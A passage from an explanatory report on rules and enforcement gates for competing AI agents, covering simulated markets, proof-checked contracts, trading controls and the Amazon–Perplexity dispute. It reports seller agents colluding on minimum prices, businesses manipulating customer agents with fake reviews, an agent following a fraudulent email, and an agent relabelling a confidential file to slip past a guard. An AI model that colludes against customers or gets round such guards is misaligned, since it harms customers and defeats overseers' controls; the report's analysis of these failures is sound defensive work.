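None of these functions tests how a deal affects outsiders. Suppose two sellers' agents use A2A to agree on a minimum price, and customers' agents then pay it with valid mandates. The messages would arrive intact and each customer would have authorized the payment, so both protocols would have worked as designed even though the customers overpaid. A marketplace has to add its own test to stop such deals.

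### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Magentic Marketplace to study what happens when both customers and businesses use agents. Agents in this market can search for businesses, exchange text messages, propose orders, and pay. The experiments used invented restaurants and building contractors. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

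Each customer wanted certain items and features such as outdoor seating. The customer's score was the order's value minus its price, and an order had value only if it met every requirement. For example, if the dishes a customer wanted cost $11 on average, an order that met every requirement was worth $22, and a customer who paid $10 for it scored 12. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and paid $10 at a restaurant without it, the score was −10.

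When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best suited the customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total outcome for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, the proprietary models still did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items. Before ordering, the agents could ask about features the rule ignored, such as parking or live music.

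In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

Agents also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer. If a marketplace's customers choose this way, its businesses have little reason to improve their offers. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may choose more carefully. Meanwhile, a marketplace could hold back all proposals until a deadline and then show them together, much as the concession protocol has both agents make their offers at once.

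In some of the experiments, businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents. They advertised fake Michelin listings and invented reviews, or falsely warned of contamination at nearby restaurants. The market's protocol carried all of these claims as ordinary text. The false warnings could harm rival restaurants, which were not part of the conversation and so could not respond.

### Sellers that stop competing

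The customers in Magentic Marketplace benefited because businesses competed for their orders. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether sellers' agents would keep competing. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product choose their prices and customers buy from the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

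When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. They still colluded after the researchers removed every direct means of communication, matching one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic doesn't report the prices or the number of runs, so it is hard to say how much customers would lose or how consistently the agents colluded.

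High prices can last without any promises. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10 and share 100 customers equally at a price of 15, so each earns 125 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 100 customers and earns 499, so the high price would not last if there were only one round. But the other sellers can see the cut on the board, and if they respond by dropping to 10 for good, the seller that cut its price earns nothing more.

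If there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, a seller that keeps its price at 15 can expect to earn 625 in total, more than the 499 it would earn by cutting the price. Customers pay a total of 1,500 per round instead of 1,000. The same kind of strategy kept both robots slow when the firms met repeatedly, but there it also protected pedestrians. Larger groups of sellers should find it harder to keep prices high. With eight sellers, keeping the price at 15 earns each only 312.5 in total, so cutting it is better unless the chance of another round is at least about 87.5%.

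### Keeping harmful deals off the table

The guarantees in this section would all be useful to a cartel. The concession protocol would help its members agree on a price. A mediator could make joining each seller's best choice by charging high prices if everyone joins and starting a price war if anyone stays out. Better enforcement would not help the customers either. A program could check every action against a contract, but Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) acknowledge in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that enforcing an agreement's clauses cannot repair an agreement "that says the wrong thing".

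Zlotkin and Rosenschein judged a protocol's efficiency by what the agents get, which leaves out customers and pedestrians. Suppose a fifth way to divide the loading dock has both firms' robots also use the pedestrian crossing during the morning rush. Firm A gains 9, firm B gains 8, and pedestrians lose 10. The product of the firms' values is 72, well above 56, so the firms would choose this division under Zeuthen's rule. Their total would rise from 15 to 17, while the total for everyone, including pedestrians, would fall from 15 to 7.

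A protocol also determines what kinds of deals the agents can make, so the landlord could exclude the fifth deal before the talks begin. If there are too many deals to list, a gate could test each proposed deal before it becomes binding. The test would need information from someone other than the two firms, since both gain by understating the danger to pedestrians. Principals may want their own test, because an agent can bargain away its user's instructions, as some of Anthropic's agents did to reach a truce.

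A marketplace could similarly refuse any deal that sets a minimum price. This would not stop agents that make such a deal through a private channel, or sellers that make no deal and only read a public board. A gate that examined each price separately would probably allow those sellers' prices. The marketplace could compare all the sellers' prices over time and impose sanctions, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did in their simulated markets. It could also hide competitors' prices from sellers, but customers' agents need to see those prices, so a seller could send an agent that poses as a customer.

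## Can a rule be imposed on an agent that refuses to cooperate?

A marketplace that tests deals before they become binding can impose a rule without the sellers' consent, but only if the sellers have no other way to make the deal. The same applies to single actions, such as entering an aisle, spending money or sending a file.

A gate checks each action an agent requests against the rule and a record of what has happened so far, then allows or refuses it. In the warehouse, the gate could be an automatic door that opens for a robot only when no other robot is in the aisle. The door would enforce the rule of one robot at a time even if both firms opposed it.

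The gate needs the record because steps that are harmless alone can add up to something forbidden. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that may read files and send messages, but may not send messages after reading a file. A gate for this rule has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows every action until the program reads one, then blocks all messages.

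### Forbidding is easier than commanding

Some monitors only watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens", which computer scientists call safety properties. It cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen.

Suppose the rule is that a seller who takes a payment must eventually deliver. If the monitor halts the seller just after the payment, the seller will never deliver. If it lets the seller carry on, the seller can put off delivery forever, and the monitor can never establish that the seller has broken the rule. The monitor can enforce a prohibition because breaking it takes a definite step, such as a second robot entering the aisle, which the monitor can block.

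The monitor could forbid a seller who has been paid to do anything except deliver. But as Schneider points out, the seller can still stop working and keep the money.

A monitor also cannot enforce some prohibitions. The rule "no customer waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because each violation happens at a definite moment. But the monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. It could enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because halting the program stops the count.

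Rules about secrets raise another problem because a monitor observes only what a seller actually did. Whether the seller's prices reveal a secret also depends on what they would have been if the secret had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, but this blocks some harmless messages too.

A gate that can take actions itself can do more than Schneider's monitor. For example, it could hold the customer's payment and refund it if the seller hasn't delivered within a week. But it can't deliver a parcel that only the seller has.

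Halting can also be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway, so the monitor that Eberhart and colleagues designed switches from a complex driving program to a simpler one instead. The complex program can remain a black box, because their safety proof doesn't depend on how it works.

### When a gate can impose a rule

Suppose an agent will try anything it can. The aisle is safe at the start, and the gate approves an action only if the aisle will still be safe during and after it. The aisle is then safe after the first action, and therefore after the second, and so on. This argument depends on four conditions:

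1. Every action that could break the rule has to pass the gate. An unguarded back door is enough to defeat it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the gate has to cover them all. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate or its records.
2. The gate needs to know the facts that the rule depends on before the action happens.
3. The rule has to forbid something, because a gate can refuse an action but can't make an agent perform one.
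4. The agent must be unable to do the same harm in a place the gate doesn't cover.

Here is how some possible rules fare:

| Rule | Can a gate impose it? |
|---|---|
| Only one robot may be in the aisle at a time | Yes, if the door is the only way in |
| No robot with worn brakes may enter | Only if somebody inspects the brakes and tells the gate the result |
| A robot must leave the aisle within five minutes | No, somebody may have to tow it out |
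| Sellers may not agree on a minimum price | Only for agreements they make through the marketplace |

The first and third rules can conflict. If A's robot parks in the aisle and refuses to move, the door will keep B's robot out all day without anyone breaking the rule of one robot at a time.

The argument also assumes that only the agents' actions can make the aisle unsafe. If a shelf might fall, or a pedestrian might walk in from the far end, the gate has to account for that before it opens the door.

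### A proof with every action

In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues published a detailed design for a gate of this kind. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The two sides sign a contract written in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
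2. Both sides verify the software of the gate, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the Airlock. They do this through remote attestation, a technique for checking which program a distant computer is running.
3. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and of the agency's €300 fee. Holding money this way until somebody finishes a job is called escrow.
4. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a few tools. They let it rate hotels, book them, download email, send the passport and claim the fee.
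5. With every request to use a tool, the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the contract's limits will hold throughout the action, whatever the outside world does in response.
6. A small program called a proof checker examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.
7. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or the contract reaches its 30-day limit, the family gets the €300 back.

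In the example session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock records each rating and reuses it. The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900.

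Later, an email that appears to come from the visa office tells the agent to send the passport to a strange address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock refuses because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't need to detect that the email is fraudulent. It also refuses when the agent tries to claim its fee before the visa has arrived.

The proofs can be simple. Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a second hotel, rated 8, for at most €700. It has to prove that 900 + 700 is no more than 2,000 and that 8 is at least 7. If the hotel were €1,150, the total would be €2,050, and the agent could not prove that this is within the limit. The agent can't substitute an easier statement, because the Airlock writes the statement to be proved.

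Other proofs may be much harder, since they have to cover everything that could happen during the action, including events the agent can't observe. The agent has to find the proof, and checking it is usually far easier. The family also doesn't have to decide in advance which bookings to allow. The agent can spend the €2,000 in any order and in any amounts, as long as it can prove that each step stays within the limits.

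### What the proof covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. They also prove that the Airlock pays the agency only if the agent has met the goal, and that payment or termination begins by the deadline. The agent can be careless, hostile or controlled by a criminal who sent it an email. They also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

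None of this guarantees the family a holiday. If the agent does nothing for 30 days, the family gets its €300 back. The Airlock can guarantee the start of the refund because it holds the money and acts on its own, but it can't force the agency to book a hotel.

The guarantees also depend on several assumptions:

| What the two sides have to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
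| The Airlock runs the agreed software, which itself keeps to the contract | Somebody changes a request after the check |
| The description of each tool covers everything it might do | A hotel adds a charge that the description ruled out |
| The records match the world | The log lists a booking that the hotel never made |
| The limits express what the family wants | A contract requires a flight and a hotel, but not for the same dates |
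| The agent has no other way to act | The agent has a copy of the payment password |

None of these assumptions is about the agent's intentions, so the family can use the same safeguards with any agent. But several depend on the behaviour of hotels, payment companies and whoever runs the Airlock.

The hotel rating is a particular weakness. It comes from an AI model and a prompt that both sides chose when they signed, and the contract guarantees only that this model gave the hotel at least a 7. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. There is also a privacy gap if the agent runs on an outside company's model, because that company receives whatever the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every action.

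Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents can produce the proofs in time and with a reasonable amount of resources, so nobody knows how practical the design is. Their paper covers only one agent under one contract, and they leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper.

### Two gates and one limit

Rivals that share a resource can together exceed its limit even when each one's gate works as designed, a problem that doesn't arise with one agent under one contract. Suppose each firm's robots use the 10-kilowatt charging line through a separate gate. A's robot requests 6 kilowatts, and A's gate approves because it has counted no use so far and 6 is less than 10. B's gate approves 6 kilowatts for B's robot for the same reason, so the line carries 12 kilowatts, which is 2 over its limit.

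Schneider's theory explains the failure. Monitors used together enforce only the combination of the rules that each enforces alone. Here those rules are "A draws at most 10" and "B draws at most 10", which together allow a total draw of 20.

One solution is a single counter for both firms. After A takes 6, the counter shows 4 left, and B's request for 6 fails. But if both gates read the counter at the same moment, each may get 10 and approve a request for 6. Each gate must therefore read the counter, check the request and update the total in one uninterrupted step. A lock can ensure this by making one gate wait until the other has finished.

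The gates should hold the lock, since an agent that held it could refuse or forget to release it. The lock also needs a time limit in case a gate crashes. But a slow gate might then approve a request after its lock has expired, so the charger has to reject late approvals.

The counter must also change before any power flows. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise record each payment before they send it, because the payment company may debit the account before it replies. The counter should free A's 6 kilowatts only after the charger has cut the power. If it relied on a message from A's robot, the robot could report that it had finished and keep charging.

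Another solution is fixed quotas. If A may draw at most 5 and B at most 5, the total can't exceed 10, and the gates never need to communicate. But A can't draw 6 even when B's robots are all out on deliveries. In the earlier charging example, where both firms wanted power, equal quotas lost only 1 out of 46 in value, but they would lose more if demand often shifted from one firm to the other.

| Arrangement | Can the line overload? | Main drawback |
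|---|---|---|
| Two counters, each with a limit of 10 | Yes, up to 20 | It doesn't enforce the joint limit |
| One counter without a lock | Yes, if two requests arrive together | It fails rarely, so tests may miss the fault |
| One counter with a lock | No, if every gate uses it | The first firm to ask can take everything |
| Fixed quotas of 5 | No, if each firm has only one quota | Power can go unused |

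A single counter also lets each firm learn about its rival's power use. If B asks for 5 kilowatts and the gate refuses, B learns that A is using more than 5. Quotas avoid this, but a firm that registers under two names may get two quotas, whereas a single counter limits the total to 10 kilowatts no matter how many names the firms use.

The landlord can combine the two approaches by letting the quotas change. To move 1 kilowatt from B to A, the landlord first lowers B's quota to 4, waits until B is drawing no more than that, and then raises A's to 6. If a message gets lost halfway, 1 kilowatt goes unused but the line stays safe. Raising A's quota first would briefly allow the two to draw a total of 11 kilowatts.

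Telling agents their quota may lead a few to request all of it even when they need less. In an experiment by Abdullah X, groups of four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, with a cap of 30 each. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, none of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they didn't know the cap, and 7 of 256 did when they knew it. None did when the instructions also told them to request only what they needed.

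### A guard that trusted a changeable label

The same author's experiment with the confidential file, part of a research programme called POLIS, shows what can happen when a gate relies on the wrong facts. Besides written rules against sending the file outside without approval, the experiment tested two guards, or gates. One looked at the permission currently shown on the file. The other tracked the file's original permission and any authorised changes to it, such as an approval or the authorised removal of sensitive details. Each set-up had 384 runs:

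| Set-up | Runs with a violation | Tasks finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checked the current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that tracked the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 failures of the first guard happened in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could make it appear safe to send. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the guard would block the outside specialist, relabelled the file and then sent it. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the four models tested had none. In extra runs on difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past the same guard 25% of the time.

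Abdullah X built this flaw into the guard on purpose and told the agents that it checked the current label. The experiment therefore measures how often agents use such a loophole when given a strong hint about it. Nobody told the agents to look for a loophole, but a competing firm might well tell its agent to do so.

No violations occurred with either the detailed written rule or the better guard. Agents with the written rule never tried to send the file without authority, while agents facing the better guard tried in 51 runs and it stopped them every time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then found a permitted way to finish the task. So an agent can still finish its task after a refusal if it can try again and has a permitted option. With only 384 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% in either case.

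A written rule worked here, although a prohibition on collusion made little difference in the simulated markets. The agent with the file had less to gain from breaking its rule, and the rule was easy to apply because sending a file is a single recognisable action and the likely excuses were described in advance. Collusion is harder to recognise because two firms divide a market through a series of output decisions, each of which might look reasonable.

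A gate would also have worked poorly in those markets, because the firms harmed their customers by producing too little of some goods, and a gate can't make a firm produce more. Sanctions after the fact were a better fit.

The file experiment doesn't show that written rules would be enough among rivals, since a competing firm can leave the rule out of its agent's instructions. A guard outside the agent would still be in place. The experiment also had only one AI model making decisions in each run, so it didn't test how several agents acting together might affect a guard.

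### Checks on trading programs

Stock markets have used gates on rival firms' programs for years. Investors usually reach an exchange through a broker, and large investors such as hedge funds often send their orders by computer. Before 2011, some brokers in the United States offered "naked" access, which let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. Some of these brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

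The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a program that repeats an order by mistake. If it sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, it sends $720 million worth of orders in two minutes.

The rule requires a broker to check orders before they reach the exchange and block any that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that look like mistakes, or that the customer isn't allowed to place. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

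Trading limits enforced by brokers meet the conditions for an imposed rule fairly well. Orders have to go through a broker, the limits are prohibitions, and the broker can compare an order with the current market price. But each broker counts only the orders it receives, so a fund that uses three brokers, each with a limit of $50 million, can send orders worth $150 million in total.

Exchanges apply price limits to orders regardless of who sent them. For most large US stocks, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Regulators introduced these limits after 6 May 2010, when the market fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered.

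Price limits can curb a fall in a stock's price that many brokers' customers cause together, even if every order passed its broker's checks. The same stock trades on several exchanges, so the exchanges all use one set of limits from a central data service, like the single counter on the charging line. But price limits can't make anyone buy. They also don't replace the brokers' checks, because a faulty program can lose a lot of money on trades at ordinary prices.

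### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers had to comply with the rule, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its software. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused function in its order-sending program and broken it in 2005 by moving some code. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then triggered the broken function, which couldn't detect when an order was complete.

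In the first 45 minutes of trading, the program sent more than 4 million orders, almost 1,500 a second, in response to 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

The program's errors were accidental, but a gate can block a wrong order whatever the reason for it. Knight lacked adequate checks at the last point before its orders went to the market. The SEC gives the example of comparing the orders leaving the program with the orders customers had placed. Such a check could have stopped the program early in those 45 minutes.

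Knight had financial limits, but it hadn't connected them to the account where the unwanted trades were piling up, so the limits lacked the data they depended on, like the guard that checked the wrong label. Another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and unlike a gate, they couldn't stop an order.

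Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Its trading loss was about 38 times as large, so the firm already had a strong reason to want working checks, and larger fines might have done little to help.

### Whose cooperation a gate still needs

A gate works without the agent's cooperation, but several other parties have to do their jobs:

| Job | Warehouse aisle | Travel contract | Stock market |
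|---|---|---|---|
| Run the gate | The landlord | Whoever hosts the Airlock | Brokers, and exchanges for price limits |
| Close other routes | The landlord, by locking the back door | The host, by isolating the agent | Exchanges, by refusing orders that bypass brokers |
| Supply the facts | Whoever inspects the brakes | Hotels, the consulate and the rating model | Exchanges and the brokers' own accounts |

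This is usually an improvement, because these parties are far fewer than the agents and easier to identify. An authority can inspect them, fine them or take away their licences, as California does with robotaxi companies. It can also hold them responsible for what passes through them. In the United States, a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its name, including its customers'.

But the parties that run gates have their own interests. If firm A ran the door to the aisle, it could keep B's robots waiting and blame the traffic. Remote attestation would let B verify that the door is running the agreed program, but A could still switch the door off. A broker earns money from its customers' trades, so it may not want to refuse many of them.

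Somebody also has to test the gate. Knight reviewed its controls, but the SEC found that it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. A better test would be to send the gate many forbidden requests, in a copy of the system where they can do no harm, and count how many get through.

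## Who should write the rules for agents online, and who answers when they fail?

Before anyone can build a gate for an online market, somebody has to decide what it will forbid. On Californian roads, the legislature and the DMV do this. Online, at least five parties could write the rules:

| Rule-maker | What it knows | How it can enforce a rule | Its conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals, by contract | What they want and what a breach would cost them | Deposits, lawsuits, refusing to deal | Harm to outsiders may cost them nothing |
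| Developers of the models | How their own models behave | Training, or closing a customer's account | Their customers may want agents that win |
| The platform | Everything agents do on its site | Blocking agents, holding payments | It may compete with the agents |
| Standards bodies | Their members' technical expertise | Only through buyers or laws that require the standard | Big firms can send the most experts |
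| Governments | Complaints and records from many platforms | Fines, licences, court orders | Lobbying, and loyalty to domestic firms |

A contract can be far more specific than a law, but two sellers will not write one that protects their customers from high prices. A developer's rule applies wherever its model is used, including on the open internet. But a principal who dislikes the rule can choose another developer's model, or run one on its own computer and remove the rule.

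Platforms are well placed to deal with harms that agents cause together. Lee and colleagues suggest that a platform could audit agents as a group if they might work together to get around a safety filter. In a prediction market, the platform could delay publishing everyone's combined bets so that agents don't simply copy the early ones. Both measures rely on data that a single principal or developer doesn't have.

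### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute over shopping agents shows what can happen when a platform writes the rules. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Amazon found the assistant operating in its store in August 2025 while Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

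In the letter, sent on 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising the assistant, identify it openly, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the store. Amazon cited security risks, including researchers' finding that criminals could trick Comet into handing over a user's data. It also objected to the shopping experience, complaining that Comet might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add items to an existing delivery.

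Perplexity answered that its agent acts on the user's behalf. In a blog post that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, the company accused Amazon of denying customers the "right to hire labor". In court, it compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to FindLaw, the court reasoned that users had given the assistant permission to enter their accounts but Amazon had not. Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) that the order never took effect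 because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to start.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user is the one accessing Amazon and the assistant is a tool. They relied on the fact that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers.

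The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. But they kept the decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds for the assistant's actions, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

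On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, relying on contract law instead. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The case is now back in the district court.

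Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ under the hacking law, but another court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. However, the people who have most clearly agreed to Amazon's terms are its customers, and in comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them. Amazon could also close their accounts.

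### Should a platform set rules for its competitors?

Amazon has its own shopping assistants and sells advertising that an agent might never look at. Perplexity argued that this advertising was Amazon's real concern, which Amazon disputed. The court case doesn't establish Amazon's motives, but Amazon's demands can be judged separately from them.

Requiring an agent to identify itself is reasonable whoever asks for it, because Amazon can't otherwise trace or stop a faulty agent. Amazon also has good reason to care how an agent stores passwords. The complaint about prices and deliveries is a much weaker safety argument, since a customer who gets a bad deal from Comet can stop using it. The demand that agents respect all of Amazon's decisions would let Amazon exclude a competitor for any reason.

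That last demand also undermines the first one. If Amazon blocks every outside agent that identifies itself, an agent can shop there only by disguising itself and escaping detection. Disguise is then the better choice unless Amazon always detects it or the penalty outweighs the benefit. If Amazon promised to admit any agent that identified itself and passed a published security test, safe agents would have good reason to be honest.

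Amazon, by contrast, began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said Muse can't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

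Amazon's spokesperson gave a reasonable reply, comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop that has to admit every agent may also have to deal with any fraud and returns they cause. But Bloomberg Law calls Amazon the world's largest online marketplace, so its refusal affects an agent's developer far more than one restaurant's refusal affects a delivery app.

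It seems sensible to let a platform write and enforce detailed security rules, but not to let it decide alone which competitors may enter. The platform should have to publish the rules and apply them to its own agents, and an excluded developer should be able to appeal to someone outside the company. Stockbrokers' trading limits work somewhat similarly, with each broker setting them under a regulator's supervision.

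### What public bodies have done

In August 2026, the Australian government published a report on multi-agent systems by Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute. They identify who could act on each risk and where nobody currently can. They conclude that many of the controls needed outside a single firm's own systems depend on other parties.

The report gives policymakers an overview but makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything. It also leaves out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so it offers limited help with a competitor that deliberately sends a rule-breaking agent.

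In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began several projects on agents in early 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing agents in January and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Another part of NIST proposed a project on how to identify agents, control what they may do, and record their actions.

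This work could give Amazon and Perplexity a common system for identifying agents, which they now lack. But the identity project's proposed examples were mostly agents that companies use internally, where a manager can require every agent to take part. NIST also doesn't regulate companies, so its standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a platform requires them. A standard would let Comet prove its identity but wouldn't require Amazon to give it access.

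The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties apply to individual AI systems. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. The company that puts such a system on the market (the provider) must manage its risks, test it and document it, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) must monitor it.

The EU AI Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse, which it defines to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. Providers must also make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise from such interaction. But each provider examines only its own system. If two hiring agents from different companies cause harm together, both providers could have tested carefully without either having seen the other's system.

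Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess "systemic risks", which can include effects across a whole market. This comes closer to covering harms that several agents cause together, but again each developer assesses its own model. A marketplace that only admits other firms' agents is neither their provider nor their deployer, so these parts of the Act do not require it to monitor them, even though it is best placed to observe them as a group. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap by requiring very large platforms to assess risks from their services, including automated exploitation.

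Sellers' agents that keep prices high usually fall outside the high-risk category. Competition law covers price-fixing, but it generally requires some agreement or contact between the sellers. Agents that match one another's prices by reading a public board may leave no evidence of either.

### When rivals agree on a safety limit

Competing firms could also write a rule together, but competition law makes this risky. American courts prohibit agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide customers, regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

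Suppose the two delivery firms agree that their robots will move at walking pace whenever a person is in the aisle. They can still compete by cutting prices, planning better routes or making more trips at night. If they instead agree that each will make at most 50 deliveries a day, pedestrians will also be safer, but customers will have fewer deliveries available and will probably pay more. The first agreement looks like a safety standard and the second like a cartel, even though the firms could state the same motive for both.

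A standard is easier to defend if it addresses a danger that outsiders can check, restricts firms no more than necessary and lets new competitors comply. How the standard is adopted matters too. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to attend a meeting and vote against allowing plastic pipes in an American safety code. The proposal to allow them lost by four votes. The Supreme Court later ruled that the company that had led the effort was not immune from antitrust liability.

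Firms may avoid even good agreements if they fear a lawsuit, since a successful antitrust plaintiff in the United States can collect three times its losses. This is the main argument for an exemption, and it is strongest in situations like the slow/fast game. But an exemption could also protect firms that present a limit on competition as a safety measure.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether AI firms need an exemption to coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. For example, firms could request a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice says whether it would object to a planned agreement. At least one expert was willing to consider an exemption.

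One respondent objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence. By the same reasoning, a court might refuse to consider the pedestrians' safety if the delivery firms capped their deliveries.

The experts whose answers the Chamber published on 17 November were discussing the idea of an exemption, not the wording of a particular bill. American law already offers milder protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. Bodies that notify the authorities of their work face only single damages, and courts must judge that work under the rule of reason. Guidance looks like the better first step for narrow limits on what agents may do, because the authorities can withdraw it if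 firms abuse it. If a limit has to reduce output, a government should probably impose it, since the firms then don't need to agree among themselves.

### Who pays when every agent complied?

Harm can occur even when each agent follows its rules. Suppose A's and B's shopping agents use websites on the same server. The hosting company allows each firm 100 requests per second, but the server fails if the total goes above 120. A's agents send 90 requests per second and B's send 60, so the server fails, and a clinic that also uses it loses bookings worth $90,000.

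Under a fault-based rule, the clinic has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. A and B can reply that they stayed within their limits, which helps their defence but may not be enough if they had reason to know that the server was overloaded. The host is easier to blame because it allowed a total of 200 requests per second on a server that could handle 120.

The result depends heavily on the liability rule and on who can pay. In the table, the court that blames all three assigns 50% of the fault to the host, 30% to A and 20% to B:

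| Outcome | Host pays | A pays | B pays | Clinic is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was at fault | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Only the host was at fault | $90,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
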